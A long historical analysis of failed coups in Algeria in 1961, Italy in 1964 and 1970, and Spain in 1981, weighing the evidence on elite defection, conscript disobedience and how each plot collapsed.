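The government also warned that paratroopers from Algeria might land. Late on Sunday evening Prime Minister Michel Debré closed the airports and asked citizens to go to the airfields if they heard the sirens and win the soldiers over. In June 1961 the British Trotskyist Ted Grant wrote that Challe was threatening Paris with an army that did not exist (Marxists Internet Archive). A book listed in the French defence ministry's library catalogue goes further, arguing that leading Gaullists manipulated officers into the putsch and invented the landing. The months of meetings at the staff college suggest that the officers needed little provoking. It is more plausible that ministers exaggerated the danger,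 although they could hardly have been sure on Sunday night that no landing was coming.

### Oran, Constantine, the navy and the air force

The plotters assumed that the commanders in Oran, in the west, and Constantine, in the east, would bring their regions into the coup. General de Pouilly in Oran had been at the military academy with Challe, who told him about the plan personally. De Pouilly stayed loyal to the government, and Challe's envoy, General Gardy, could not change his mind. Legion paratroopers took the city of Oran anyway. A bank director who came back from there on 25 April gave the Swiss consul the impression that the rest of the west had not joined the coup, not even Sidi-bel-Abbès, the Legion's headquarters town.

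In Constantine, General Gouraud changed sides repeatedly. He promised Challe his support on the night of 21 April, then withdrew it. On 23 April he spoke to the minister Louis Joxe and the chief of staff, General Olié, who had flown out from France, and prepared a declaration of loyalty to de Gaulle. Then Zeller arrived, and after what the historian Maurice Vaïsse calls a "stormy" conversation between the two men, Gouraud declared his support for the coup. Mouillé (2016), a gendarmerie captain in Constantine, recalls in his memoir *Alger ne répond plus !* that the whole army headquarters there had already joined the coup by dawn on 22 April.

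Loyal commanders were not necessarily safe. Mouillé remembers General Simon arriving in great secrecy at the Constantine barracks of the gendarmerie, a military police force, on the night after the putsch began, his car between two armoured vehicles. The region's prefect, its senior civilian official, also took refuge there. The gendarmes had expected a revolt and had hidden powerful radio sets in the attic of a barracks outside the city, so that they could reach Paris on frequencies the army did not know.

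The navy mostly stayed with de Gaulle. Challe and Jouhaud, both air force generals, had hoped for more support from their own service, but most of its officers were unenthusiastic. Rynja counts General Bigot, the air commander in Algeria, among those who refused the generals' orders. This is doubtful, because Jouhaud had hinted at the plan to Bigot beforehand, and on 25 April Bigot was close enough to Challe to urge him to give up.

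General Nicot, a senior air force officer in Paris, at first refused to find the generals a plane, but then helped to arrange their secret flight. When the government ordered the armed forces to fire on any rebels who attacked the mainland, Nicot and several other senior officers did not pass the order on. Unlike the generals who had openly refused Noske in 1920, they kept quiet, so the government may not have known how weak its defence was.

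Vaïsse divides the officers into loyalists, putschists and *attentistes*, who waited to see which side would win. His book *The Algiers Putsch* (2021) draws on newly opened archives and presents two new findings, one about how the generals behaved as a body and the other about de Gaulle's role. Mouillé was scathing about the gendarmerie commands in Algiers and Oran, which he says also waited. As in Berlin, this waiting helped the plotters on the first night but hurt them once they needed others to join.

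### How the coup stood on Sunday afternoon

Sunday was also the generals' best day. Gouraud had joined them, Salan had arrived from Spain, and Challe said on the radio that the putsch could count as a victory.

Over the weekend the Italian consul general in Algiers gave the rebels no chance. His Belgian colleague had heard from a general who had seen Challe and Jouhaud and was astonished at how little they had prepared. Their only hope seemed to be that the movement would spread. The Swiss consul recorded these views after the coup had collapsed, so hindsight may have made the doubts seem stronger. But before Salan left Madrid, his host there, the former Spanish minister Ramón Serrano Suñer, had also warned him that the generals lacked resolve and had already lost.

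Supplies were another problem. Zeller had calculated that Algeria held enough money and materials for three months, roughly the time Challe needed, but they turned out to be enough for two weeks at most. On Monday a deputy governor of the Bank of Algeria told the Swiss consul that a strict blockade from France would be disastrous within days. Algeria had no refinery, so petrol would soon run out, as would milk and medicines. He was still willing to work with the generals and to print banknotes if necessary, unlike the Reichsbank in 1920. But he admitted that the senior officials still at liberty would return to work only if someone with authority took responsibility for it.

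The consuls also refused to help. On Monday they agreed to avoid the rebel leaders for as long as possible, partly because the generals had cut the consuls' communications and might use any meeting as propaganda. The Spanish consul general pretended not to hear when Salan asked to see him.

### De Gaulle speaks

De Gaulle spoke on television and radio at the same time, wearing his general's uniform. In the text the Ministère des Armées quotes, he mocked the leaders as "a handful of retired generals" and called the men behind them ambitious fanatics. He forbade every French person, and above all every soldier, to carry out their orders, and told the country to use all means to block their way. He also announced that he was using Article 16 of the constitution, which gives the president emergency powers, and ended by asking the French people to help him.

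A few years earlier, most soldiers in remote posts would have struggled to hear him. Valve radios were heavy and fragile and usually stood in the living room. The portable transistor radio reached French shops in 1956, and sales boomed in 1959 and 1960. It ran on ordinary batteries for up to six months. Brazzoduro describes conscripts pooling their money to buy one and leaving it on in kitchens and common rooms. They preferred commercial stations broadcasting from outside France, such as Radio Monte-Carlo, to Radio-Alger, the official station in Algiers. Above all, they listened for the date when their own intake would go home.

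Radio Monte-Carlo repeated de Gaulle's speech every hour. People in Algeria also copied it onto leaflets, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of civil-resistance cases.

The speech gave soldiers a legal reason to refuse. A conscript whose lieutenant passed on Challe's orders could now answer that the president had forbidden him to obey, much as Brecht had answered Kapp's man in Berlin. The anarchists had no reason to flatter de Gaulle, yet their editorial describes the speech as decisive because it made the conscripts' spontaneous opposition legal.

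Listening in groups may have mattered too. A conscript in a common room heard the order and saw that the men around him had heard it, so he could expect some of them to refuse as well. Brazzoduro describes the shared listening, but its effect on the conscripts' expectations of each other is an inference from Singh's theory.

### Conscripts, pilots and clerks

On Monday 24 April soldiers at Orléansville stopped supporting the coup, and conscripts rebelled in several other places. In Algiers a ship carrying soldiers who wanted no further part in the coup left the harbour, and the riot police let it go. One of the rebel colonels had to send paratroopers to replace them.

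The conscripts resisted mostly by staying in barracks, ignoring orders, stopping work and "accidentally" failing to pass on radio messages. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, soldiers also lost documents, slowed transport and set up committees to run their regiments in place of their officers, and at least one circulated a petition of loyalty to the government. Zunes (2017), in *Civil Resistance Against Coups*, gives a similar list but says it was mid-level officers who lost the orders. Neither account gives the number of units involved, so the scale of the resistance is uncertain.

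In a few cases conscripts arrested officers who supported the coup, but *Soutenir le contingent*, published in the left-wing weekly Tribune Socialiste on 6 May 1961, reported that they had frequently used force. It said that conscripts, often risking their lives, had confronted lieutenants and captains who were ready to let the paratroopers pass or to spread Challe's appeals. The weekly belonged to the Unified Socialist Party (PSU), which opposed the war and was defending the conscripts against a government that it accused of treating them as troublemakers. In November 1960 the party had printed a leaflet telling soldiers to refuse orders to occupy public buildings in a coup. Some conscripts may therefore have encountered the idea of disobeying such orders before de Gaulle's broadcast, though it is unclear how many saw the leaflet.

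Pilots deprived the generals of aircraft. According to Zunes and the Global Nonviolent Action Database, pilots flew more than half of the transport and fighter planes out of Algeria, while others faked engine failure. The two accounts are too alike to count as separate confirmation. Rynja gives no number and describes the withdrawal as a government precaution to bring planes back to France before the rebels could seize them. Both descriptions may be true, since pilots who obeyed Paris were also defying Challe. Either way, an airborne attack on the mainland became much harder.

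Civil servants loyal to the government stayed at home, or went to work and hid files. This resembled the refusal in the Berlin ministries but probably mattered less, because Kapp had moved into the seat of national government, while the officials who could order a blockade of Algeria were still working in Paris.

### A strike of one hour

Over the weekend the French unions and political parties held mass meetings and called a general strike for Monday afternoon. About 10 million workers took part, nearly as many as in Germany in 1920, but they stopped work for only one hour. The strike was a show of strength and could not directly harm the generals across the Mediterranean.

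Volunteers also formed civil defence groups, which *The Times* found to consist mainly of manual workers. Hundreds of people went to the airfields and prepared vehicles to block the runways.

Zunes argues that this mobilisation showed hesitant officers how much harm a coup would do, including how many unarmed civilians they might have to kill. The ten-regiment example fits this argument, but Zunes does not name a commander whom the strike influenced, and most of the important commanders had chosen sides by Monday afternoon. The anarchist editorial attributes the strike's success more to de Gaulle's firmness than to the calls to strike. The strike would have mattered more if the generals had landed troops in France.

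### Challe gives up

On Monday evening the generals appeared before a crowd at the Forum, the square outside the government building in Algiers. Rynja puts their supporters there at between 50,000 and 100,000. Several consuls who saw the demonstration thought it drew 20,000 people at most and noticed no Muslims. The May 1958 revolt had drawn strength partly from scenes of Muslims and Europeans celebrating together, so the absence of Muslims was a bad sign for a movement that claimed to speak for both.

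By Tuesday Challe could see that he lacked the support and supplies he had counted on. Officers he had expected to join were still waiting. The police in Algeria returned to the government's side, and Paris ordered troops home from West Germany after deciding that they were reliable. Challe told Debré that he would surrender. Zeller and Salan were furious, and Salan's followers planned a second coup to put him in charge, but soon found that the soldiers would not obey him.

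That evening the rebel radio called the people of Algiers to the Forum. The generals came out onto the balcony to address them, but the microphone did not work, so they sang the Marseillaise and left. Gendarmes and conscript units moved into the centre, and the last paratroopers abandoned the government building early on 26 April. The Global Nonviolent Action Database reports that the rebels killed at least three people over the four days. The Swiss consul heard that there had been more fighting and bloodshed than anyone admitted.

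Loyal troops barely fired, and they often withdrew when they came close to rebel units, although de Gaulle had called for any means to be used to stop the rebels. Their restraint probably helped prevent a civil war, but it also meant that the government never found out how many of its soldiers would have fought for it.

### How much the radios decided

The story that de Gaulle defeated the coup by transistor radio has spread well beyond the Gaullists. Mitsuishi, in *De Gaulle's 'victoire du transistor' of 1961 against Generals' Putsch*, says that de Gaulle quickly broke the coup by combining the radio with passive resistance, and praises the move with a line from Frederick Forsyth's thriller *The Day of the Jackal*. The order of events supports a weaker version of the story.

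| Who | What they did | Before the broadcast on Sunday evening? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General Massu | Refused to lead the coup | Yes |
| Admiral Querville and General Simon | Declared their loyalty by telephone | Yes, on the first night |
| General de Pouilly in Oran | Refused to join Challe | Yes |
| General Gouraud in Constantine | Wavered, then joined the coup | Yes |
| Pilots | Flew aircraft to France or claimed engine trouble | Unclear |
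| Conscripts | Disobeyed, delayed and sometimes arrested officers | Mostly after, though many were hostile earlier |
| 10 million workers in France | Went on strike for an hour | No, though the unions had already called it |
| Police in Algeria | Returned to the government's side | No |

The date of the conscripts' first resistance is the hardest to establish. Rynja writes that the speech opened their eyes and the refusals followed on Monday. Grant, who credits the French masses with the victory, writes that the conscripts began organising almost from the start. Mouillé had a better view than most, because he asked gendarmerie posts across the Constantine region to report rebel units as "red" and loyal ones as "blue". He writes that it very quickly became clear that the Legion and the paratroopers were in revolt, that officers elsewhere were divided and that their men were openly hostile.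 He does not give a day, and he was writing from memory. It is most likely that most conscripts disliked the coup from the beginning and that the speech led many of them to disobey.

The generals held Radio-Alger for 37 hours before de Gaulle spoke on Sunday night. They used it to claim victory early and to promise conscripts shorter service, but this head start was not enough. The promise conflicted with their aims, because keeping Algeria meant continuing the war. Mouillé says that soldiers in the mountains followed events on transistor radios and resented being stuck in Algeria, and he counts this as one of several reasons the coup failed.

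Transistor radios may therefore have mattered even before de Gaulle's broadcast. Anyone with one could pick up stations from outside Algeria all weekend, so the generals could never convince the whole army that they had won. De Gaulle's speech added an explicit order to disobey the generals, and three-quarters of mainland voters had backed him three months earlier. His return to power had also satisfied the rebels of 1958. In 1961 the generals were asking soldiers to defy him, and they had no comparable figure to offer instead.

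According to Rynja, the historian John Ambler thought that the putsch would have failed anyway, but that the conscripts made it fail much faster. Grau finds signs that the generals were divided and hesitant soon after the rising began, and notes that in the newsreels three of them looked apprehensive and only Challe stared confidently into the camera. The 2011 edition of Vaïsse's history credits de Gaulle in its title, *Comment de Gaulle fit échouer le putsch d'Alger* ("How de Gaulle made the Algiers putsch fail"). These judgements are compatible, because de Gaulle did more than give the speech. His government sent Joxe and Olié to rally the commanders, arrested the plotters in Paris and blockaded Algeria.

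Ambler is probably right about the outcome. The generals had little prospect of holding Algeria for the months they needed without Oran, the navy or Paris, and with only two weeks of supplies. The best argument for giving the broadcast more weight is that Gouraud joined the coup on the day of the speech, while other officers were still waiting. If de Gaulle had stayed silent, more of them might have joined Challe. But the conscripts' refusal to move made joining pointless, because a general who did so after Sunday could no longer be sure of bringing his troops with him.

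### The emergency powers

Chevallier (1962), in *L'article 16 de la Constitution Française*, shows that before de Gaulle used Article 16, the government declared an ordinary state of emergency on 22 April while he asked the Constitutional Council for its opinion. Article 16 requires both a serious and immediate threat to the republic's institutions, independence, territory or treaty obligations, and a breakdown in the regular functioning of the constitutional authorities. On 23 April the Council found that the revolt met both conditions, noting that the rebels had locked up officials and a minister.

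The first measures under Article 16 appeared on Monday 24 April. They extended the state of emergency, allowed the authorities to intern people who took part in or encouraged subversion, made it easier to punish disloyal officials and soldiers, and raised the limit on police custody from five days to fifteen. The armed forces ministry dismissed several senior officers under the new powers the same day. The threat of dismissal may have worried a few waverers, but the coup lasted only one more day.

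On 25 April de Gaulle told parliament that its work would continue as normal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the authorities had stopped functioning. His use of Article 16 was not a self-coup, because the constitution provided for the powers and parliament kept sitting. But he kept the article in force until 30 September, five months after the four-day putsch. In August, when members of parliament used their right to meet under Article 16 to discuss farming, he wrote that no pressing national danger explained the session and that it would be unconstitutional for them to pass laws. The day before he gave up the powers, he extended the state of emergency and the internment rules until July 1962.

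## Italy, 1964 and 1970: the Piano Solo and the Borghese plot

Neither Italian plan got as far as the seizures in Berlin and Algiers. In 1964 the commander of the Carabinieri, a military force that also does ordinary police work, prepared to occupy key buildings and arrest left-wing politicians, but he never gave the order. On the night of 7 to 8 December 1970 Prince Junio Valerio Borghese, a wartime naval commander, gathered men in Rome to overthrow the government and then sent them home. The press exposed the first plan after three years and the second after three months, so the public had no chance to resist either.

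### The Carabinieri alone

General Giovanni de Lorenzo had run SIFAR, the military secret service, before he took over the Carabinieri. By 25 May 1964 he had drawn up the Piano Solo, or "Solo Plan", which the Carabinieri would carry out alone, without the army or the ordinary police. According to the magazine *L'Espresso*, he meant to deploy about 20,000 men, with 5,000 of them in Rome, roughly the number that had occupied Berlin in 1920. They would take over radio and television stations and the offices and newspapers of the Communist and Socialist parties. They would also arrest politicians, trade unionists and intellectuals from a list and hold them at a base in Sardinia. The base belonged to Gladio, which *The ghost of Machiavelli* (Ganser, 2006) describes as a secret army that trained to fight as guerrillas after a Soviet invasion or a Communist takeover.

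Aldo Moro's centre-left government, which included the Socialists, fell on 26 June. President Antonio Segni, a conservative Christian Democrat, had to find a new one, and he was losing patience with the demands of the Socialist leader, Pietro Nenni. On 15 July, during the coalition talks, Segni received de Lorenzo at the presidential palace. Within days the parties agreed on another government under Moro, and the Socialists settled for a weaker reform programme. According to some accounts, Segni had asked de Lorenzo for the plan.

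Eugenio Scalfari and Lino Jannuzzi revealed the plan in *L'Espresso* in May 1967. De Lorenzo sued them, and they avoided prison only because they won seats in parliament the next year, which gave them immunity. The government kept the results of its own investigation secret until the early 1990s.

### A coup plan or a threat

The choice of targets is the best evidence that de Lorenzo was planning a coup. A force preparing for Communist riots might guard a television studio, but would have no obvious reason to occupy the Socialists' newspaper, since the Socialists were in the government when he finished the plan.

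On 23 June 1964 an informant also described a coup plan to American army intelligence officers, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Commanding General, U.S. Army South European Task Force*. Right-wing politicians would bring large groups of war veterans to Rome for a patriotic demonstration. If the far left held a counterdemonstration, the Carabinieri would step in and the armed forces would then take charge of law and order. The informant said that the local police were unreliable because politicians controlled them, which might explain why someone would want to use the Carabinieri alone. He added that Segni knew of the plan.

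This is weaker support than it looks. The informant never mentioned the Piano Solo, and he named Randolfo Pacciardi, a former defence minister, as coordinator. In a report dated 28 May, quoted in the same telegram, de Lorenzo dismissed Pacciardi's supporters as a "motley group" that military leaders did not take seriously. De Lorenzo may have been hiding his intentions, or he may have wanted nothing to do with Pacciardi. American officers had passed on similar reports of coup plans in 1958 and 1959, and no coup had followed.

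The other reading is that the Piano Solo was a contingency plan used mainly to frighten the Socialists. Members of a later parliamentary inquiry into terrorism took roughly this view. In a paper that the Chamber of Deputies published with the inquiry's documents, they say that the "rattling of sabres" strongly influenced the political crisis of 1964. Rumours of a coup circulated during the talks, so the threat could work even though the details were secret. De Lorenzo's failure to act also fits this reading, since there was no need to arrest anyone once the Socialists had given way.

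The second reading explains the outcome better, although the Socialists may have had other reasons to compromise. On that reading, the affair was also a soft coup that partly succeeded. Politicians made concessions before anyone found out what the armed forces would do, as in Paris in May 1958. On either reading, refusal did not defeat the Piano Solo, because de Lorenzo never gave his men an order they could have refused.

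### Borghese looks for allies

Borghese had commanded a naval raiding unit and stayed with Mussolini's German-backed republic after Italy's surrender in 1943. After the war he went to prison for his actions against the partisans. In September 1968 he founded the National Front, which wanted to replace the parties with a strong anti-communist state. *The Relationship Between the United States and the Italian Right-Wing* (Cardillo, 2025) dates his serious preparations for a coup to the end of 1969, when the government chose not to declare a state of emergency after a bomb attack in Milan.

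On 26 January 1970 Borghese visited the American embassy and told a diplomat, Charles Stout, that he already had a shadow government with a "prefect" in every province. Stout asked whether a group outside the system could overthrow it so simply. Borghese replied that what counted was the opinion of those who could lead, since "the people as such follow the decisive leader", according to Stout's note in the CIA's *Prince Junio Valerio Borghese and the National Front* (1970). But the Front knew what a strike could do. Borghese also left a memorandum complaining that about 10 million workers had walked out in the latest general strike, and that the Communists wanted to be able to paralyse the country within hours.

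The embassy learned much more that summer. Borghese's followers approached Hugh Fenwick, an American businessman who chaired the Republican Party's branch in Italy, and Fenwick went to Ambassador Graham Martin. Cardillo cites three telegrams that Martin sent to Washington in August. On 7 August he wrote that he saw no immediate danger of a Communist takeover. He expected that a successful coup would meet violent opposition that only massive repression could put down, and that a failed one would push Italy sharply to the left. On 10 August he reported on Fenwick's secretly taped talks with Remo Orlandini, Borghese's deputy. On Martin's instructions, Fenwick had told Orlandini that the United States would not support the plotters. On 11 August, almost four months before the coup attempt, Martin reported that President Giuseppe Saragat and the defence minister, Mario Tanassi, knew about the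 plot.

An Italian report from early 1971 makes the plotters sound harmless. An unnamed author wrote it for the Interior Ministry, and the CIA passed the text on in *The National Front* (1971). According to the report, the Front's leaders chose ministers for their planned government at meetings in May and June 1970. At the last meeting, in a Rome restaurant, they had been drinking wine when they closed the doors and windows and sang the Fascist anthem. Many supporters found all this ridiculous and left the Front. The author concluded that Borghese had too few followers and too little money for a coup, and that his claims of support from the armed forces were false.

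The report may be right about the Front's weakness, but it omits a major event. Plotters had entered the Interior Ministry two months before the CIA sent the report to Washington.

### The night of 7 to 8 December

The plotters called the operation Tora Tora, after the Japanese signal at Pearl Harbor. They planned to kidnap Saragat, kill the chief of police, and occupy the defence and interior ministries and the state television studios, where Borghese would read a proclamation. The table draws on Cardillo for Rome and Milan, and for the other places on witnesses quoted by the inquiry members.

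| Place | Who gathered | What they were supposed to do | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rome, Interior Ministry | Neo-fascist militants | Take weapons for the other plotters | They left when Borghese called off the coup |
| Rome, a gymnasium | Men under Sandro Saccucci, a paratroop lieutenant | Arrest Communist and Socialist members of parliament | They never set out |
| Rome, near the television studios | 187 armed forestry guards | Occupy the studios | They turned back |
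| Outskirts of Milan | Soldiers from Verona under Amos Spiazzi, an artillery officer | Occupy Sesto San Giovanni, a Communist suburb | They returned to barracks |
| Venice, outside the naval command | Soldiers and civilians | Help control the city | They went home soon after gathering |
| Passignano, in Umbria | 18 armed militants | Attack the Communist Party's offices and television relays | They got the order to withdraw at four or five in the morning |
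| Reggio Calabria | Militants expecting Carabinieri uniforms | Patrol with the Carabinieri and arrest opponents from a list | They went home shortly before two |

The forestry guards belonged to a state corps that looks after woodland and were an unlikely force to lead a coup. They came closest to seizing an important target, the studios, where Borghese could have announced that he had won. The Velvet Rocket (2010), a personal blog, describes two unknown men meeting them near the studios and ordering them to retreat. None of the more reliable sources used here confirms the encounter.

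Much of the plan depended on the Carabinieri joining. Martino Siciliano, who expected to become police chief of Venice, said his group would have collected its weapons from Carabinieri barracks, but only after the coup succeeded. When a friend phoned to say the coup was off, he flushed his identity cards and armbands down the toilet.

The evidence for a nationwide mobilisation is weaker than the number of witnesses suggests. The Milan judge Guido Salvini took most of these statements between 1992 and 1994, more than twenty years after the event, and some contradict each other. Spiazzi said he got a radio order to move, asked for and received confirmation, and had reached the edge of Milan when the order to turn back arrived. But Enzo Ferro, a soldier under his command, remembered Spiazzi personally telling the men in Verona, about 150 kilometres away, at half past one that the operation was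 over. Ferro also thought it was a Saturday, although 7 December 1970 was a Monday.

In 1984 an appeal court acquitted all the defendants, ruling that there had been no attempted coup, only a private meeting of a few men in their sixties. The judges ruled before Salvini collected his evidence, and their file was incomplete because the secret service, by then called SID, had removed material about senior officers before handing over its papers. The entry into the Interior Ministry suggests that the court went too far, since one of the intruders kept a submachine gun, which became a key exhibit. In *Un colpo di stato mancato*, Tonietto (2016) argues from the later inquiries that the danger of a coup was real. But that does not mean Borghese had all the troops his followers expected.

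### Why Borghese stopped

Borghese himself gave the order to stop and never explained why, even to his closest collaborators. His side claimed in public that people had gathered to protest against a visit by President Tito of Yugoslavia and gone home because of heavy rain. This is hard to believe because men involved had been inside the Interior Ministry.

**Promised officers withdrew.** This is one of two explanations that the inquiry members leave open. They suggest that support Borghese had counted on disappeared at the last moment and that he decided the coup was hopeless. Paolo Aleandri gave another parliamentary inquiry a more specific version, which he had heard from Fabio De Felice, one of those involved. In this account, the Carabinieri were no longer available and the order to stop had come from Licio Gelli. Gelli later became notorious as the head of P2, a secret Masonic lodge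 with members throughout the state. Andrea Brogi, a militant from a Tuscan group who had waited at Passignano that night, also said that Gelli had stopped the coup, but he too had only heard it from someone else. Blitz Quotidiano's *Piazza della Loggia senatore Pellegrino fu attentato di matrice neofascista* reports that the inquiry's chairman, Giovanni Pellegrino, believed the neo-fascists of those years had backers in the state who eventually abandoned them, but he did not say that this happened on the night of the coup.

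The explanation is plausible because the plan could not work without the Carabinieri. But the evidence is second-hand, and no witness names an officer who broke a promise.

A SID report that Cardillo found in the Italian state archive describes a telephone call shortly before two in the morning, in which an unidentified caller told Borghese to send everyone home. The time roughly matches what the witnesses in Verona and Reggio Calabria remembered, so there may well have been a call. But it does not explain much, because the caller could have been reporting that the Carabinieri had backed out, that the Americans had said no or that the police were waiting.

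**The plotters lacked American approval.** The main witness is Adriano Monti, a plotter who later wrote a memoir. He claimed that Fenwick brought him conditions from the White House in November 1970. American forces in Italy would stay out, while the Carabinieri and all three Italian armed services had to take part. A Christian Democrat whom Washington trusted would then lead the government and hold elections within a year, without the Communists. The Americans would accept only Giulio Andreotti, and Monti admitted that he did not know whether Andreotti had agreed.

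Monti's story is hard to reconcile with Martin's telegrams, because Fenwick himself had delivered the American refusal in August. Fenwick may have exaggerated his influence, or Monti may have embellished the story. Cardillo thinks that the Nixon administration opposed the coup but deceived Borghese into expecting its support, to warn Italian politicians not to move left. He shows the opposition well, but his case for the deception rests mostly on Monti and on his own reading of American motives. According to the SID report, Fenwick also telephoned a naval base in Malta, where four NATO ships were waiting and officers would call President Nixon for final approval. This seems to come from claims by Orlandini, who had good reason to boast of powerful friends.

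In 1974 *L'Espresso* accused Martin of helping to prepare the coup, an allegation recorded in a CIA note. His August telegrams, however, show that the embassy refused to help. Borghese went ahead anyway, so the refusal does not explain why he changed his mind four months later. The lack of American approval would be a more plausible cause if he had still expected that approval until the night of the coup attempt.

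Spiazzi later testified that the coup was never meant to succeed. He said government forces would have crushed it at once under an emergency plan called Esigenza Triangolo, and the Christian Democrats would have used it to justify martial law and mass arrests. On this account, Borghese stopped because he realised the state had set a trap.

Spiazzi's explanation is the weakest of the four. Martin's telegrams give it some support, since Saragat and Tanassi knew of the plot in August. SID had also followed the National Front from its foundation, but the inquiry members say that SID's papers showed no countermeasures. A government looking for a pretext could have announced on the morning of 8 December that armed fascists had been inside the Interior Ministry, yet the public heard nothing until the newspaper *Paese Sera* broke the story on 18 March 1971. Spiazzi was also a suspect, and it helped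 him to say that he had been following official orders.

The inquiry members also suggested that Borghese, or whoever stood behind him, never intended to finish the coup and wanted only to frighten people, as de Lorenzo may have done in 1964. De Felice likewise said that the mobilisation had no real chance and that Gelli used it for blackmail. A secret mobilisation seems unlikely to have frightened the public, though it might have frightened the few politicians who knew about it. The loss of promised military support remains the most likely explanation, mainly because it requires the fewest people to have been pretending.

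### Who refused

If the Carabinieri did back out, Borghese's plot failed through elite defection, because allies he expected never joined. Their withdrawal would resemble General de Pouilly's refusal in Oran to join Challe, except that his refusal is on record.

The better-documented refusals came from outside the armed forces, and Martin's is the clearest. Several former members of the Sicilian Mafia testified that it also refused to help, although Borghese had offered pardons for convicted mafiosi in return. The witness Giacomo Lauro said that in Calabria the De Stefano clan favoured the coup, while clans with ties to the Christian Democrats opposed it. None of this shows that the Mafia's decision stopped Borghese, who still gathered his men.

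The plot met no mass noncooperation. Nobody called a strike because almost nobody knew about it, and the ordinary soldiers who did know had little time to refuse. Ferro said that Spiazzi told his men to wait in their dormitory in civilian clothes and warned them that they could not back out. Ferro was frightened, and another soldier was excited. The order to stop arrived before either had to act.

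The plotters expected resistance. Spiazzi's soldiers were heading for Sesto San Giovanni because its factory workers were the most likely to fight back. In Venice, according to the militant Carlo Digilio, the plan called for at least 600 people to keep essential services running. A colonel there could supply sailors and soldiers to operate the boats. Given what his memorandum had said about the last general strike, Borghese may have thought about another when he called off the coup, but there is no evidence that he did.

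## Spain, 23 February 1981: the assault on parliament and the garrisons that did not follow

At about 6:22 on the evening of 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero led some 200 men of the Civil Guard, a military police force, into the Congress of Deputies in Madrid. Almost every deputy and minister was there for a vote on a new prime minister. Tejero held them for nearly 18 hours while he waited for the army to act. Only one of the army's eleven regional commanders, Jaime Milans del Bosch in Valencia, revolted. Several others wanted to join him but waited for each other, and in at least one region the commander's own staff obstructed him.

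### An army with grievances

The dictator Francisco Franco had died in 1975, and many senior officers disliked what followed. In *La VII Región Militar durante el golpe de Estado del 23F*, Muñoz Bolaños traces the coup partly to violence by ETA, the Basque separatist group, which killed 76 people in 1979 and 92 in 1980. In September 1980 General Manuel Gutiérrez Mellado, deputy to Prime Minister Adolfo Suárez, warned that some commanders were lying in wait for an opportunity and that "ETA gives them plenty of arguments". Officers also resented the legalisation of the Communist Party and the new powers of the regions. Unemployment rose from about 250,000 in 1975 to almost 1.6 million in 1981. The governing party was falling apart, and Suárez resigned on 29 January 1981.

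Tejero had served in the Basque Country. In November 1978 he planned an earlier coup, known as Operation Galaxia after the Madrid café where the plotters met, but an officer who knew of it informed on him. A court martial sentenced him to seven months and a day. He left prison determined to try again, this time by seizing Congress.

### What Tejero was waiting for

Two hundred men were enough to capture the politicians but not to govern Spain, so the plan gave Milans the larger task of occupying his own region and persuading the other captains general (the regional commanders) to occupy theirs. The Brunete armoured division, the army's most powerful unit, would take Madrid under the pretext of keeping order. With the army visibly in charge, the captive deputies would accept General Alfonso Armada as prime minister.

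Milans had spent the previous weeks looking for support. In *La V Región Militar durante el golpe de Estado del 23-F*, Muñoz Bolaños lists four captains general whom Milans met in Madrid between 7 and 9 February: Merry Gordon of Seville, Elícegui of Zaragoza, Campano of Valladolid and De la Torre of the Balearic Islands. On the night of the coup, Milans asked the same four for help.

He had some reason for hope. A former subordinate of Elícegui remembered him telling his unit commanders in October 1980 that soldiers might soon have to step forward again and offer their lives, as their comrades had done in the past. But Armada later recalled that Merry Gordon, Elícegui and Campano considered Milans very brave and good company for a drink, though not fit to lead a coup.

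### Madrid and Valencia

Tejero's men fired shots inside the chamber, although Armada had wanted a bloodless operation. In Valencia, Milans sent about 1,800 men and dozens of tanks into the streets. Part of the Brunete division began to move near Madrid, but General Guillermo Quintana Lacaci, the captain general there, held it back. After one in the morning, a major from the division joined Tejero with about a hundred men, far too few to take the city.

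Soldiers also occupied the state broadcaster, RTVE, and state radio played military music at eight o'clock. According to the Catalan newspaper Ara's *Six agents of the Spanish secret services were involved*, files that the government released in 2026 show that these soldiers had orders to shoot to kill. One of them said on the telephone that the first shot was to go in the air and the second was to hit. The soldiers left later that evening and never used the station to announce that the army had taken power, a step Singh would have advised.

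The government's side still had a working chain of command. General José Gabeiras, the army's chief of staff, ordered the captains general to keep their troops in barracks. The government had picked him in 1979 because it trusted him, and its decision to pass over Milans and the commander in the Canary Islands angered much of the army. Muñoz Bolaños credits Gabeiras with keeping many regions from mobilising for the plotters even though their commanders wanted to.

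While the cabinet was held in Congress, the junior ministers met at the Interior Ministry as an acting government. Most accounts name Francisco Laína, the director of state security, as its head, although Muñoz Bolaños names Mariano Sánchez Harguindey, another Interior Ministry official. Laína spent much of the night on the telephone to the regions. The police drew up a plan to storm Congress but dropped it because they expected between 80 and 110 deaths.

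### The captains general

During the evening Quintana Lacaci wrote down where he thought each captain general stood. *El País* published his notes ten years later.

| Region | Captain general | Quintana Lacaci's judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Madrid | Quintana Lacaci | Loyal to the king |
| Seville | Merry Gordon | Waiting for the others before joining; an officer named Urrutia had helped to restrain him |
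| Valencia | Milans del Bosch | In revolt |
| Barcelona | Pascual Galmés | Law-abiding at heart, but would follow Zaragoza |
| Zaragoza | Elícegui | Kept ringing to ask what Quintana Lacaci would do |
| Burgos | Polanco | Completely loyal |
| Valladolid | Campano | Very doubtful; wanted to do more than go on alert |
| Galicia | Fernández Posse | Law-abiding at heart, but would follow Burgos |
| Granada | Delgado | Completely loyal |
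| Balearic Islands | De la Torre | Waiting to see what happened; would join Milans |
| Canary Islands | González del Yerro | Doubtful, then loyal once he learned about Milans and Armada |

These notes are the closest match in the five cases to the list of thresholds in the ten-regiment example, except that some commanders were watching a particular neighbour rather than counting how many had joined. If Elícegui had come out for Milans, Pascual Galmés would have followed, and that might have persuaded De la Torre and Merry Gordon to join. In that case, five of the eleven regions would have been in revolt, with Campano still undecided.

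The notes record only one man's impressions from telephone calls, so this chain of events is speculative. Much of the other evidence comes from Milans and Armada, who had an interest in showing that their colleagues had supported them, while the captains general had just as strong an interest in denying it.

González del Yerro's loyalty had little to do with democracy. Milans testified that González del Yerro called the coup an outrage from the start, and Ara's *A group of coup plotters with links to Tejero* describes him as the first commander to oppose it. But according to Quintana Lacaci, he also asked why Armada should become prime minister and not another soldier, meaning himself. One of the 2026 files names him as the intended leader of another coup, and Catalan News' *Declassified documents reveal that 6 intelligence agents were involved in 1981 coup* (2026) gives its planned date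 as 24 June 1981. The file has no clear author, so it is weak evidence that he agreed to lead that coup.

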